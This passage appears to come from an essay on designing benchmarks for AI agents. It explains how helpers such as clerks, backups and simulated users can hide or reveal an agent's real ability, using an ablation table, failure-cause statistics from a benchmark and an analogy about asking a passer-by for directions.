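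A designer can therefore learn more from some runs without the clerk than from many more runs with the clerk. The same applies to events. The table shows how three agents would do on the quiet-room task if the designer switched the import, the backup and the clerk on and off. It assumes that any import happens after the first write and before an agent that checks its work rechecks the booking.

| What happens after the agent's turn to write | Writes the note and leaves | Writes, checks and repairs | Does nothing |
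|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The import blanks the field | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The import blanks the field and the backup restores it | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The import blanks the field and a clerk adds the note unasked | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The first two agents look equally good when both the import and the backup are on. Turning off only the backup shows that one of them can recover from a problem and the other can't. Turning off the import as well shows that both can add a note in ordinary conditions, so the agent that doesn't check gets fair credit for that ability.

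Microsoft sorted the failed runs on ThinkingBox by main cause. On average across models, 77.5% contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. In another 12.1%, the agent made a wrong change, and in only 2.5% it looked things up but never attempted the required change. A helper who quietly repaired failed calls would therefore hide the most common weakness of these agents, which is failing to recover from such problems.

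Sometimes the designer can't remove the helper without changing the task, as when a customer has to reseat the SIM card or Morris has to ask somebody. The designer can instead vary how good the helper is. Lackey imagines Morris behaving exactly as before but asking a passer-by who always confuses the Sears Tower with another building. Morris ends up with a false belief, and the difference between the two results comes entirely from the passer-by. In a benchmark, the designer could pair a weak and a strong agent each with a weak and a strong helper. If the score changes a lot with the helper and hardly at all with the agent, it is weak evidence of the agent's ability. Jain and Sandhu varied only the helper, giving one agent seven different simulated users.

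The agent also needs to know who is available. If the designer tells it in its instructions that a clerk checks every booking in the evening, it may sensibly leave a note it is unsure about for the clerk to write. If the designer then removes the clerk without changing the instructions, the agent will fail because it relied on a false statement, even if it could have written the note itself.
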